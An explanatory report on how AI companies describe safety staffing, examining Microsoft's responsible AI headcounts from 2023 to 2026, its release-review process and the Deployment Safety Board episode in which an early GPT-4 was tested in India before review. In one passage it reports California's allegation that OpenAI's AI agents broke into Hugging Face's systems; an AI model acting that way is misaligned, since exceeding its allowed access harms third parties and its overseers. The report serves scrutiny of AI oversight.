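# How AI companies describe their safety staffing in transparency reports and government submissions

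## The documents and what a staffing claim can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish accounts of how they manage the risks of their products. In many of these accounts, they describe how many people work on safety, what they review before a release, and whom they report to. Outsiders have few other ways to judge how much effort a company puts into safety. However, the statements are hard to compare, because "safety" can cover anything from protecting children to preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and a person who "works on" it may do so full time or for an hour a week.

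Several of the documents grew out of two government initiatives in 2023, one American and one British.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is the White House's fact sheet from that day. Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

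The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. They include testing before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), labeling AI-generated content and reporting publicly on major new models. Safety staff appear in one line, under the heading of research on societal risks, where the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The text doesn't specify a team size, define trust and safety, or explain what a company would have to do to empower these teams. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

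An Associated Press story published by PBS the same day, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the government had never created a way to monitor compliance.

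Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. For the indicator on trust and safety teams, they checked whether a company identified such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed this indicator, though it had the highest overall score at 83.3%.

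A fail is weak evidence about a company's safety staff, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no sufficient public document. A company with a large and powerful team that it never described publicly would also get a zero.

Some signatories later published updates on how they were carrying out the commitments. Wang and colleagues list eight companies that released such material or otherwise discussed their conduct, and they single out Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments with the actions it has taken. They found other updates too general to verify, and they sometimes disagreed with a company about how to classify its actions. Meta, for example, counted its publications about its models' capabilities and limits as fulfilling the commitment to share information. The researchers credited them as public reporting instead, because they took information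 sharing to mean more than what a company tells everyone. Neither side disputed what Meta had published, but they defined information sharing differently, and definitions often differ in the same way for staff numbers.

### Reports, submissions and frameworks

A transparency report is a document, usually yearly, in which a company describes how it governs its AI across the whole business. Microsoft's is the clearest example. In its own list of pledges from July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised an annual report to inform the public about how it manages AI. Customers and partners read it too. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes them as eager to learn how the company had scaled up its programme, and adds that trustworthy AI is good for business. A report of this kind is therefore partly sales material, and the company can change what it counts from one year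 to the next.

Google's equivalent is a yearly progress report on how it applies its AI Principles, the company's rules for developing and using AI. Google renamed the report the Responsible AI Progress Report in 2025.

In this report, "transparency report" means a yearly document about a whole company. The White House text and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 use the term for a document about a single model.

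The summit submissions began in September 2023, when the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Six companies published theirs on 27 October, days before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the purpose was to boost transparency and spread good practice. The government also published its own paper of suggested practices, which it said were not mandatory policy. In the announcement, it named no one to check the submissions and set no penalty for inaccurate ones.

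Safety frameworks are narrower, setting out how a company will test its frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) for severe risks, and what it will do if a test goes badly. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and at another summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks in force by December 2025. METR found nine common elements, none of which is the number of staff. All twelve frameworks address accountability, which can include naming the people responsible for carrying out the policy.

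Outside checks on frameworks are uneven. In the version of its framework that METR examined, Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its own procedures. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Whether a false statement has legal consequences

A company can face legal action over a voluntary statement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a July 2023 commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, applies this to the White House commitments. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes on data transfers. It also considers the overall impression a statement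 leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording only partly protects a company. US states have almost the same powers.

It is uncertain how far this applies to claims about staff. The legal test, as summarised in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, is whether a material statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A headcount is easier to prove false than a pledge to "empower" a team. It may be harder to show that the headcount was material, because few people choose a chatbot by the size of its maker's safety team, although a bank that buys AI services after reading a transparency report might care. Kelley Drye gives no example about staffing and concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so there are few court rulings to go by.

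Enforcers have since moved towards specific claims. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reported in August 2026 that the FTC had dropped broad theories about AI tools as such and was pursuing concrete misrepresentations. California went further that November, when it sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit, which concerns safeguards and monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests partly on the state's unfair competition law and alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with its assurances about those safeguards. The allegations do not depend on staff numbers, but if the state wins on the claim about misleading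 assurances, other companies will have reason to word their general safety assurances more carefully.

### The four parts of a staffing claim

A complete claim about safety staff would state how many people work on safety, how much of their time they spend on it, what counts as safety work, and what the team has the authority to decide. Companies rarely state all four.

A headcount counts each person who does the work equally, whatever share of the week they spend on it. Full-time equivalent expresses staff time as full-time jobs, so two people working half time count as one. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for research and development statistics, defines the two measures separately and also distinguishes an organization's own employees from external contributors. AI companies could report safety staff in the same way. The distinction between employees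 and outsiders would matter for them too, because some of the people who test models are contractors or academics.

The measures can give very different results for a hypothetical company that has a central team, safety specialists in its product departments, and a network of "champions", who promote good practice in their own department alongside another job.

| Group | People | Share of time on safety | Full-time equivalent |
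|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Specialists in product departments | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Champions | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 55 |

The company can truthfully report that 100 people work on safety. It can also report 55 if it counts full-time equivalents, or 20 if it counts only the central team. A reader who sees "100" in one document and "20" in a news story two months later may conclude that the company has cut four-fifths of its safety staff, even though its staffing has not changed.

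Definitions of safety work vary widely. "Responsible AI", the usual corporate term, covers fairness, privacy and misuse as well as safety. A narrower count might include only researchers who study severe risks from frontier models. Some companies don't clearly separate safety work from other work. Under the framework that METR examined for Magic, a small developer of coding models, the engineering team runs key performance tests, so a count of safety staff could include all of those engineers or none of them.

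A team's mandate, meaning what it may decide, is the hardest part of a staffing claim to express as a number and probably the most important. Twenty people who can stop a release have more influence than a hundred who can only advise. A company may also make a claim about independence without giving any figure. In 2023, Microsoft promised that experts independent of the product teams would red-team high-risk systems, meaning they would deliberately attack the systems to find failures. Testing that promise would require knowing whom the red-teamers report to and what happens when they find a problem, not how many of them there are.

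### Same date, same unit, same team

A company's figure and an outside figure contradict each other only if they refer to the same date, use the same unit and describe the same team.

Even within one document, counts can cover different periods. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the count of red-team operations covers calendar year 2025, while the count of release reviews covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft published the report on 1 September 2026. A lay-off that August would not have made either count wrong, but a reader in September could easily have taken both as current.

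The unit has to match because headcount and full-time equivalent differ, and the team has to match because companies reorganise. Suppose the invented company dissolves its central team, lays off eight of the 20 members, moves the other 12 into product departments and recruits 30 more champions. Its headcount rises from 100 to 122, but its full-time equivalent falls slightly, from 55 to 54.5. The company can accurately announce 22% growth in safety staff in the same week as a newspaper accurately reports that it has disbanded its safety team.

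If the figures conflict even though the date, unit and team all match, the company may have made a false claim. Readers first need to rule out the more ordinary explanations that the company changed its definition or that something happened after it published. In other cases, the company and its critics give different accounts of the same events, and no public evidence shows which is right.

### Evidence from outside the documents

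Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports because they considered it fairer to let each company control its own score by deciding what to publish. As a result, their method cannot detect when a company's conduct differs from its documents. Outside evidence can reveal such differences, but its quality varies.

Leaked audio of an internal meeting preserves the exact words and often identifies the speaker. It is strong evidence of what managers told their staff, but weaker evidence that what they said was true, because a manager may be mistaken or trying to calm people down. The leaker may also have released only part of the recording.

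Named former employees can describe what a team did and whether anyone listened to it, and they put their reputations behind the account. Their direct knowledge ends when they leave, and few of them saw the whole company. Some have a grievance, and others may say less than they know because they signed an agreement not to criticise their former employer. In the framework METR examined, Anthropic committed not to impose such agreements in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

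People who still work at a company will often speak only anonymously. The reader then has to trust the journalist's judgement of who the sources are and how they know what they claim. Several anonymous sources who agree are stronger evidence than one, unless they all heard the story from the same colleague.

A company's confirmation is usually the best evidence that a reorganisation or lay-off took place, particularly when the news is unwelcome. But these confirmations tend to be narrow. A spokesperson may acknowledge that a team no longer exists and add that its members continue their work elsewhere, without saying how many stayed or whether they can still delay a release.

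## Microsoft's count of responsible AI staff, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Two months later it announced that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI. Microsoft could close a specialist team and still report a growing total because the total included people across the business, most of whom also had other duties.

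### The Ethics and Society team

The fullest account of the closure is *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer based on interviews with current and former employees and audio of an internal meeting. At its largest, in 2020, the team had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of lay-offs of 10,000 employees across the company.

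The Office of Responsible AI, a separate group that wrote the company's principles and rules, survived the lay-offs. A former member of Ethics and Society said people would read those principles and not know how to apply them. Ethics and Society showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers picture the harm a product might do. In its last months, it was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

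The audio comes from a meeting after the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones after them, to customers quickly. Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the team's concern about Microsoft's negative effects on society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered, saying the pressures remained the same.

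Montgomery also denied that the team was going away. He said it was "evolving", with more of the work moving from the central hub to the product teams. Most members did transfer elsewhere in Microsoft, but about five months later the company closed what was left. The recording can't show whether he already expected the closure or Microsoft decided on it later.

Natasha Crampton, the head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, gave the company's account in a May 2023 blog post, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. She wrote that the year before, Microsoft had invested in the team behind Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to models such as GPT-4, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then wound down the rest of the Ethics and Society team, which affected seven people. Crampton called this a hard decision and said the company had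 learned from experience which structures worked best. She argued that putting a single team or discipline in charge of responsible AI would not have met Microsoft's objectives.

The two accounts agree that most of the team moved and that the final cut affected about seven people, but they differ on the reason. Crampton's post explains the change as better organisation and doesn't mention pressure to ship. Montgomery gave his staff both explanations in the same meeting. The two are compatible, since a company might move specialists into product teams because it thinks they will be more useful there and because it wants the products out sooner. Still, the recording is good evidence that a senior manager presented speed as the cause.

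Neither account gives the number of people who transferred. Subtracting seven from 30 gives 23, but that may be wrong because the figure of 30 dates from 2020 and some members may have left before the reorganisation. It is also unclear how much time the transferred staff spent on responsible AI in their new jobs.

The team could recommend safeguards, but others decided which ones to adopt, as a dispute over Bing Image Creator illustrates. In 2022 the team's researchers wrote a memo about the tool, which generates pictures from text using an OpenAI model. They had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees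 told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of test countries. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made changes other than the two the researchers suggested.

Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery had named, chaired Microsoft's Responsible AI Council jointly with Brad Smith, the company's president. Crampton presented this joint leadership as a sign of commitment. It put a powerful executive in charge, but it also meant that one of the people overseeing responsible AI was pressing for fast releases.

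The closure would barely change Microsoft's total. Seven people are 2% of 350, and even the full team of 30 would have been less than 9%. Those who moved to design teams could also have stayed in the count if responsible AI remained a core part of their work.

### From nearly 350 to over 400

Crampton said that 129 of the nearly 350 people (about 37%) worked on responsible AI full time, and that for the others it was "a core part of their jobs". She didn't say how much of a job counted as a core part, but many companies disclose less. She also said that Microsoft would hire more people, assign more of its existing staff to responsible AI full time, and train others.

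A year later, Microsoft published its first annual transparency report, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). By then, over 400 people worked on responsible AI, more than half of them full time. Microsoft also reported that what it calls its responsible AI community grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023.

The 16.6% growth figure doesn't quite match the round numbers beside it, since going from 350 to 400 is an increase of 14.3%. Rounding probably explains the difference. Crampton had written "nearly 350", and 16.6% growth from a starting count of 344 to 350 gives 401 to 408, which fits "over 400". Microsoft presumably had exact counts, since it calculated the growth to one decimal place, but it published only the rounded ones.

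The full-time figures are more informative than the growth rate. If the new total was 408, more than half means at least 205 full-time staff. Full-time staff therefore increased by at least 76, or 59%, while the total rose by only about 58. The part-time group must have shrunk, from about 221 people to 203 at most. The lowest possible totals also imply a fall, from 215 to no more than 200.

Some part-time members probably switched to full-time work, as Crampton had said they would. Others may have left the count while new full-time hires joined it. The dates also differ slightly, since the 129 is from May 2023 and "more than half" describes the staff around the time of the 2024 report.

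Microsoft gave no full-time equivalent for either year. The table shows estimates based on its headcounts, which were 350 people (129 full-time) in the first year and 408 (205 full-time) in the second. The estimates vary with the share of the week the other members are assumed to have spent on responsible AI.

| Share of the week that part-time members spend on responsible AI | Full-time equivalent, May 2023 | Full-time equivalent, 2024 report | Increase |
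|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 151 | 225 | 49% |
| 25% | 184 | 256 | 39% |
| 50% | 240 | 307 | 28% |
| 100% | 350 | 408 | 17% |

If part-time members spent the same share of their time on responsible AI in both years, the amount of work grew faster than the headcount, and Microsoft's 16.6% understates that growth. If their average share fell from 50% to 25%, however, the full-time equivalent grew by only 7%, and if it fell from 50% to 10%, the full-time equivalent shrank by 6%. A fall is a serious possibility because of who the part-time members were.

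### Who the total includes

Over 140 members of the community, about a third, were champions. If none of them worked on responsible AI full time, they made up roughly 70% of the part-time members.

Microsoft said that senior leaders accountable for responsible AI chose the champions from their own organisations. The champions helped colleagues with problems, offered guidance and advised on the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for building AI systems. They also trained other members of the community in their part of the business.

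Much of this resembles the Ethics and Society team's work helping product staff make sense of the principles. But a champion usually has another job and belongs to the organisation whose products he or she advises on. A champion may therefore hear about a design problem months before a central office would, but may also find it harder to object when his or her own managers are in a hurry. Microsoft described champions as advisers and did not mention any power to delay a release.

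More than 50 of the champions joined during 2023. It is not clear how many joined in the second half of the year, so the share of the 16.6% growth that came from champions is unknown. Microsoft also didn't say how many hours they spent on the work. In 2023 Crampton had set a loose minimum, that responsible AI be a core part of the person's job. The passage in the 2024 report that gives the new total doesn't repeat this condition. Microsoft may have kept it without mentioning it, but a reader can't be certain that the two totals are based on the same definition.

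The rest of the growth was among full-time employees. Microsoft said it had added them in central infrastructure for responsible AI, red-teaming, and assessing whether products were ready to launch. These jobs are closer to what most outsiders would picture as safety work. The company did not give a number for any of the three areas, so the 76 or more additional full-time staff could have been mostly red-teamers or mostly software engineers building internal tools.

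The community also had members outside engineering, in research, policy and sales, with backgrounds ranging from linguistics to physics. Some provided expert knowledge and others set up procedures for complying with the rules. All of this work may be useful, but the total doesn't show how many people test new models for dangerous capabilities.

Press coverage made the group sound more unified than it was. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) called it a "team" responsible for making sure AI products were safe. Microsoft's word, "community", is vaguer but more accurate, because its members worked in different departments and often had another main job.

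Bloomberg Law reported that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. The growth of about 58 was therefore not all new hiring, though an engineer who moves from building a product to testing it still adds to the testing.

### Was it 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce?

Two days after the 2024 report came out, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that "at most" 4% of the company's AI workforce was working on responsibility.

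The Center assumed that 400 people, more than half of them full-time, came to about 300 full-time equivalents. It then divided that figure by 7,133, the number of AI employees that the data company glass.ai had attributed to Microsoft in March 2023. The result is 4.2%.

The figure of 300 full-time equivalents assumes that the part-time members spent about half their week on responsible AI. That is possible, but Microsoft never said so, and it may be too high for champions. If the part-time members spent a quarter of their week on it, the result falls to 3.6%, and counting only the full-time staff gives 2.9%.

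The Center divided full-time equivalents by what appears to be a headcount. Using headcounts for both raises the share to 5.7% (408 divided by 7,133), so 4% is not a true maximum. The Center did say that the number of AI staff had presumably grown since March 2023, which would lower the share. For 408 people to make up only 4%, however, the AI workforce would have had to reach 10,200, an increase of 43% in about a year. Microsoft was expanding quickly in AI at the time, but the Center offered no later figure.

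Even with better numbers, a percentage of the AI workforce makes sense only if the responsible AI community is part of that workforce, and Microsoft's community included people in policy and sales whom glass.ai may not have classed as AI employees. The 4% is best read as a rough comparison of size. Microsoft had between 17 and 35 AI employees for each person working on responsible AI, depending on how one counts.

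The Center's other objection was that "responsible AI" covered too much. One of its weaker examples was the claim that the responsible AI team had been accelerating discoveries in the natural sciences, which has little to do with whether Microsoft's own products are safe. In the transparency report, however, Microsoft listed that as a goal of a programme that gave outside academics access to its AI models. The report doesn't show that any of the 400 people were doing the scientific work.

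The Center made a stronger case about research into when programmers find code suggestions most helpful, which it compared to market research. Microsoft had listed this research among studies meant to help users judge AI output and avoid relying on it too much. A tool that helps someone catch an error in AI-written code reduces a risk and also makes the product better to use. The same researcher can be working on both, so a headcount probably can't separate safety work from product work.

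The Center for AI Policy also noted that words such as "catastrophe", "weapon" and "nuclear" were missing from the report. Searching for words is a crude test, since Microsoft did write about the risks of frontier models and planned to have outsiders red-team highly capable ones for biological and cybersecurity risks. But Microsoft never said how many of its own staff worked on severe risks, which was what the Center most wanted to know.

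### What replaced the headcount

The 2025 transparency report does not include the total size of the responsible AI community, the number of full-time staff or the number of champions. The governance section of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the people involved but has no headcount either.

| Document | Community | Full-time staff | Champions | Employees who completed the ethics course |
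|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, May 2023 | Nearly 350 | 129 | No number | No number |
| Transparency report, May 2024 | Over 400 | More than half | Over 140 | 99% |
| Transparency report, 2025 | No number | No number | No number | 99% |
| Governance section, 2026 report | No number | No number | No number | 99% |

Microsoft gave no reason in 2025 for leaving the figures out. The omission is not evidence of a cut, and Microsoft wrote that it continued to invest in growing the community, which suggests an increase. Without a number, nobody outside the company can check whether the community grew.

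The 2025 report replaces the count with more detail about roles. Each division had a corporate vice president accountable for following the rules, a division lead who ran the work day to day, and lead champions who kept teams informed. The vice presidents also sat on the Responsible AI Council. For some purposes this is more useful than a total such as "over 400 people", because if a product causes harm, it helps to know that a particular executive was accountable for it.

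The same report suggests that Microsoft may have left out the total simply because the community had become difficult to count. Microsoft distinguished a "governance community", made up of the Office of Responsible AI and the network of leaders and champions, from a wider responsible AI community. The wider community also included specialist engineers, the AI Red Team, an internal ethics committee called Aether, and Microsoft Research. It is unclear whether it included every researcher at Microsoft Research or only those studying responsible AI. Depending on the answer, Microsoft could have published very different totals for the same workforce.

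By 2026, Microsoft's description of its responsible AI community included people who build custom AI systems for customers. They had submitted about 30% of the cases that went to its review of sensitive uses of AI. Having trained people among the builders probably leads to better submissions. But a total that included them would combine people who check systems with people who submit systems for checking, and comparing it with the 2023 figure of 350 would require knowing how many of each there were.

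Most of the remaining figures are about training. In all three transparency reports, Microsoft says that 99% of employees had completed its ethics course, which includes material on responsible AI. The course is compulsory, so the figure mainly shows that Microsoft enforces attendance. It can't show much improvement because it can rise by only one percentage point. Because all employees take the course, the figure would also stay at 99% if the company doubled or halved its specialist staff.

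Microsoft's attendance figures are hard to compare across years because it has counted different events each year. In 2024 it held seven learning sessions on responsible AI with 6,798 attendees in total, an average of 971. Anyone who went to all seven was presumably counted seven times. In its 2026 report, Microsoft gave a figure of more than 4,000 attendees at over 45 sessions since January, or roughly 90 per session. The lower average doesn't necessarily mean that interest fell, because the sessions belonged to different programmes and the 2026 figure covers only part of a year.

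Microsoft also reports on hackathons, events where employees build experimental projects. For 2023 it reported more than 11,000 projects focused on AI, and for 2024 it reported 738 AI projects that included a focus on responsible AI. The 2024 figure covers a narrower category, so the two don't show a decline.

A few of the newer figures are more informative. Microsoft reported that over 3,000 engineers attended workshops on anticipating attacks against AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. This figure at least identifies a skill and the people who need it. Microsoft also wrote that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, but this figure doesn't show how much time they spent on it. Later reports include counts of reviews and red-team operations, which measure the amount of work rather than the number of people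 available to do it.

Microsoft still publishes headcounts on other subjects. The 2026 report gives employment at Microsoft's data centre in Quincy, Washington, as approximately 400, about the size of the whole responsible AI community two years earlier.

The missing numbers matter most when Microsoft cuts jobs, as it did in 2025 and 2026. In 2023, outsiders could compare the loss of seven people with a published total and see that it was relatively small, whatever its effect on the work. Without a total or a list of team sizes, they cannot do the same for the later lay-offs.

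## Microsoft's description of its release reviews

Since Microsoft stopped publishing the size of its responsible AI community, its account of how it checks products before release has become the main public evidence of what that community does. The company describes the steps in some detail and reports how many cases go through them, but says much less about what the reviewers decide. At least once, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with the public in India before the promised review had taken place.

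### The steps before a release

A review begins with the team building the product. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires the team to write an impact assessment, which sets out what could go wrong, whom it could harm and what the team will do about it. Microsoft's 2024 report gives the example of Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks. While working on the assessment with its champion, the team realised the product might need closer scrutiny and submitted it to a programme called Sensitive Uses.

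Employees must report an AI system to this programme if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty workplace safety alarm might
- restrict or undermine human rights, as image recognition in public spaces might if it discouraged people from assembling

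These triggers are based on a product's possible effects on people rather than the underlying model's capabilities. Microsoft covers severe risks from frontier models in a separate safety framework.

The Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Uses programme. Its staff confirm that a case meets one of the triggers, review the risks with the product team and set requirements specific to that project. Particularly high-impact cases also go to a panel of employees with expertise in areas such as human rights, social science and security. For Copilot for Security, one worry was that analysts would come across offensive material or malicious code in the evidence they examined. The team decided that the tool would show such material only when an analyst asked for it.

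Generative AI products go through a second kind of review, whether or not they meet a Sensitive Uses trigger. The product team takes its plan for handling risks to experts elsewhere in the responsible AI community, who can add recommendations and requirements. Microsoft says that by 2026, employees answered a few factual questions about a product and an automatic system sent them the requirements that matched its level of risk. This probably saves the experts a lot of time on minor features. But a wrong answer could leave a risky product with the requirements for a low-risk one, which is presumably why Microsoft introduced new quality checks alongside the system.

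High-risk generative AI products are also supposed to be reviewed by the AI Red Team, a central group that Microsoft set up in 2018. Microsoft's summit submission (Microsoft, 2023) and the accompanying blog post, *Progress with our AI commitments*, both describe the group as independent of the teams that build models and products. Neither document explains whom the red team reports to or what happens if a product group wants to launch despite its findings.

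Product teams do some red-teaming themselves, and the central group concentrates on the highest-risk systems. Microsoft says this group tested every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service in 2024, and every release that year in Phi, the company's family of small language models. In the year covered by the 2026 report, Microsoft also had outside help with testing from ten firms with general expertise in AI risk, and from eight firms and government institutes that specialised in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

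The Responsible AI Council is at the top of the structure, and in the summit submission Microsoft gave it the job of confronting difficult questions. The council's regular meetings are quarterly, so it can't approve thousands of releases a year. It may step in on unusually hard cases, but Microsoft gives no example of a release the council decided.

### Who can refuse a release

In 2024, Microsoft came closest to describing a power to refuse a release. It wrote that senior experts could set further requirements before a product launched. If the experts found gaps, they would discuss them with the product team and its leaders and agree on what to do next.

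A requirement that a team must meet before launch can hold back a release, provided that someone enforces it. But Microsoft's descriptions of its release decisions in the 2024 and 2026 reports name nobody who can reject a product outright. Microsoft also doesn't say who decides when the experts and the product's managers disagree. The council would be the natural place to take such a dispute, although one of its chairs, Kevin Scott, had pressed for fast releases.

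The case studies in those two accounts all end with a launch, though the products changed before release. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator, the team found that it could draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive, knowing that this would also block some harmless pictures. Microsoft first opened Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, only to selected American adults, because they matched the group it had studied.

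These restrictions are real and put the company at some disadvantage. But Microsoft chose the examples, and not all of them are about safety. In its example on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, Microsoft mentions tests for insecure code but publishes results only on productivity and satisfaction. For instance, it reports that 90% of surveyed developers said they wrote better code.

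### Counting reviews

Microsoft has published some activity figures every year, although it changes the period and sometimes the unit.

| Activity | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Uses submissions | 300 | – | – | Over 450 |
| Generative AI cases | – | Over 1,300 | – | Nearly 2,500 |
| AI Red Team operations | – | 67 | More than 100 | – |

When Microsoft's first report came out, the Sensitive Uses team had received over 900 submissions since 2019. By June 2026, the total was over 1,900. If the earlier total ran to the end of 2023, about 1,000 submissions arrived in the following two and a half years. Of these, 450 came in the year to June 2026, which leaves roughly 550 for the 18 months from January 2024 to June 2025, or about 370 a year. Submissions therefore seem to have risen fairly steadily, from 300 a year to 370 and then 450.

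Generative AI cases grew by about 90% between 2024 and the year to June 2026, while red-team operations rose by about half from 2024 to 2025. There were around 19 generative AI cases for each red-team operation in 2024, and around 25 when comparing cases from the year to June 2026 with operations from 2025. The second ratio is rough because the two periods overlap by only six months, and one operation may cover several products. Still, it suggests that the great majority of generative AI releases never reach the central red team, which may be sensible if most are small changes to existing products.

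The numbers don't include outcomes, though Microsoft could report how many cases the reviewers approved without changes, approved with conditions, delayed or refused, and how many the product teams withdrew. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a company with no refusals might have reviewers who approve everything or product teams who drop bad ideas before submitting them. Without any outcomes, an increase in cases is evidence of more products and more paperwork, and only indirectly of more safety.

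The 2026 report also describes the same figure in three ways: nearly 2,500 cases that employees submitted for guidance, nearly 2,500 reviews that Microsoft conducted, and nearly 2,500 releases that it assessed. Taken literally, this would mean that every case was reviewed and none was dropped, but Microsoft probably used the words loosely. Either way, subtracting the releases from the submissions does not show how many proposals failed.

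Microsoft also doesn't say how many people handle the cases. If 20 experts worked on them full time and shared them equally, each of the 2,500 cases a year would get about two days of one person's time, assuming 250 working days. With 100 experts, each case would get about ten days. Two days could be enough for a new button in Word but far too little for a medical chatbot. The automatic routing also makes it harder to compare years, because a review in 2026 may involve less expert time than one in 2024.

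Microsoft did publish one set of outcome figures. It asked NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, to test whether Microsoft Designer would make pictures supporting false stories about politics and elections. Of 275 images, 12%, or about 33, had problematic content. Microsoft then improved the safeguards, retested the prompts that had failed and reported that the share had fallen to 3.6%. That matches 10 of the original 275 images, so about 10 of the 33 failures probably remained. The second test is weaker evidence than the first because Microsoft ran it itself, on prompts it already knew about. Still, the two percentages are more informative than the number of reviews.

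### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in enough detail to compare its claims with events. The description answered the UK government's request for information on nine areas of safety practice, and appeared under the one on scaling up AI capabilities. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would trigger a review before its first release or its later use in a product. Staff at both companies prepared detailed records for the board, showing how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft would then do its own review of the product that used the model.

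Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation required them, and had used them for several frontier models, "including GPT-4".

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team, gave the New York Times a different account (Roose 2024). He said that safety procedures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. The board found out after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users but, according to Kokotajlo, did nothing to stop a wider release.

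Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The NZ Herald's version of the article includes only this denial.

After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said further research had found "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. In software, a flight is a trial of a new feature on some users. Shaw confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said it approved them later.

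More than a year earlier, in February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users appeared to have used Bing's new chatbot months before it made news by telling Roose that it loved him. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well have been true of the first tests, but Microsoft didn't mention that a later trial had included an early GPT-4.

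Microsoft's confirmation settles whether it skipped its own review, because a company has little reason to admit that if it isn't true. The evidence for other parts of the story is weaker. Kokotajlo heard about the missing approval from colleagues, and Microsoft has not confirmed that the board did nothing afterwards. "Small" is Microsoft's own description, and the company gave no number of users.

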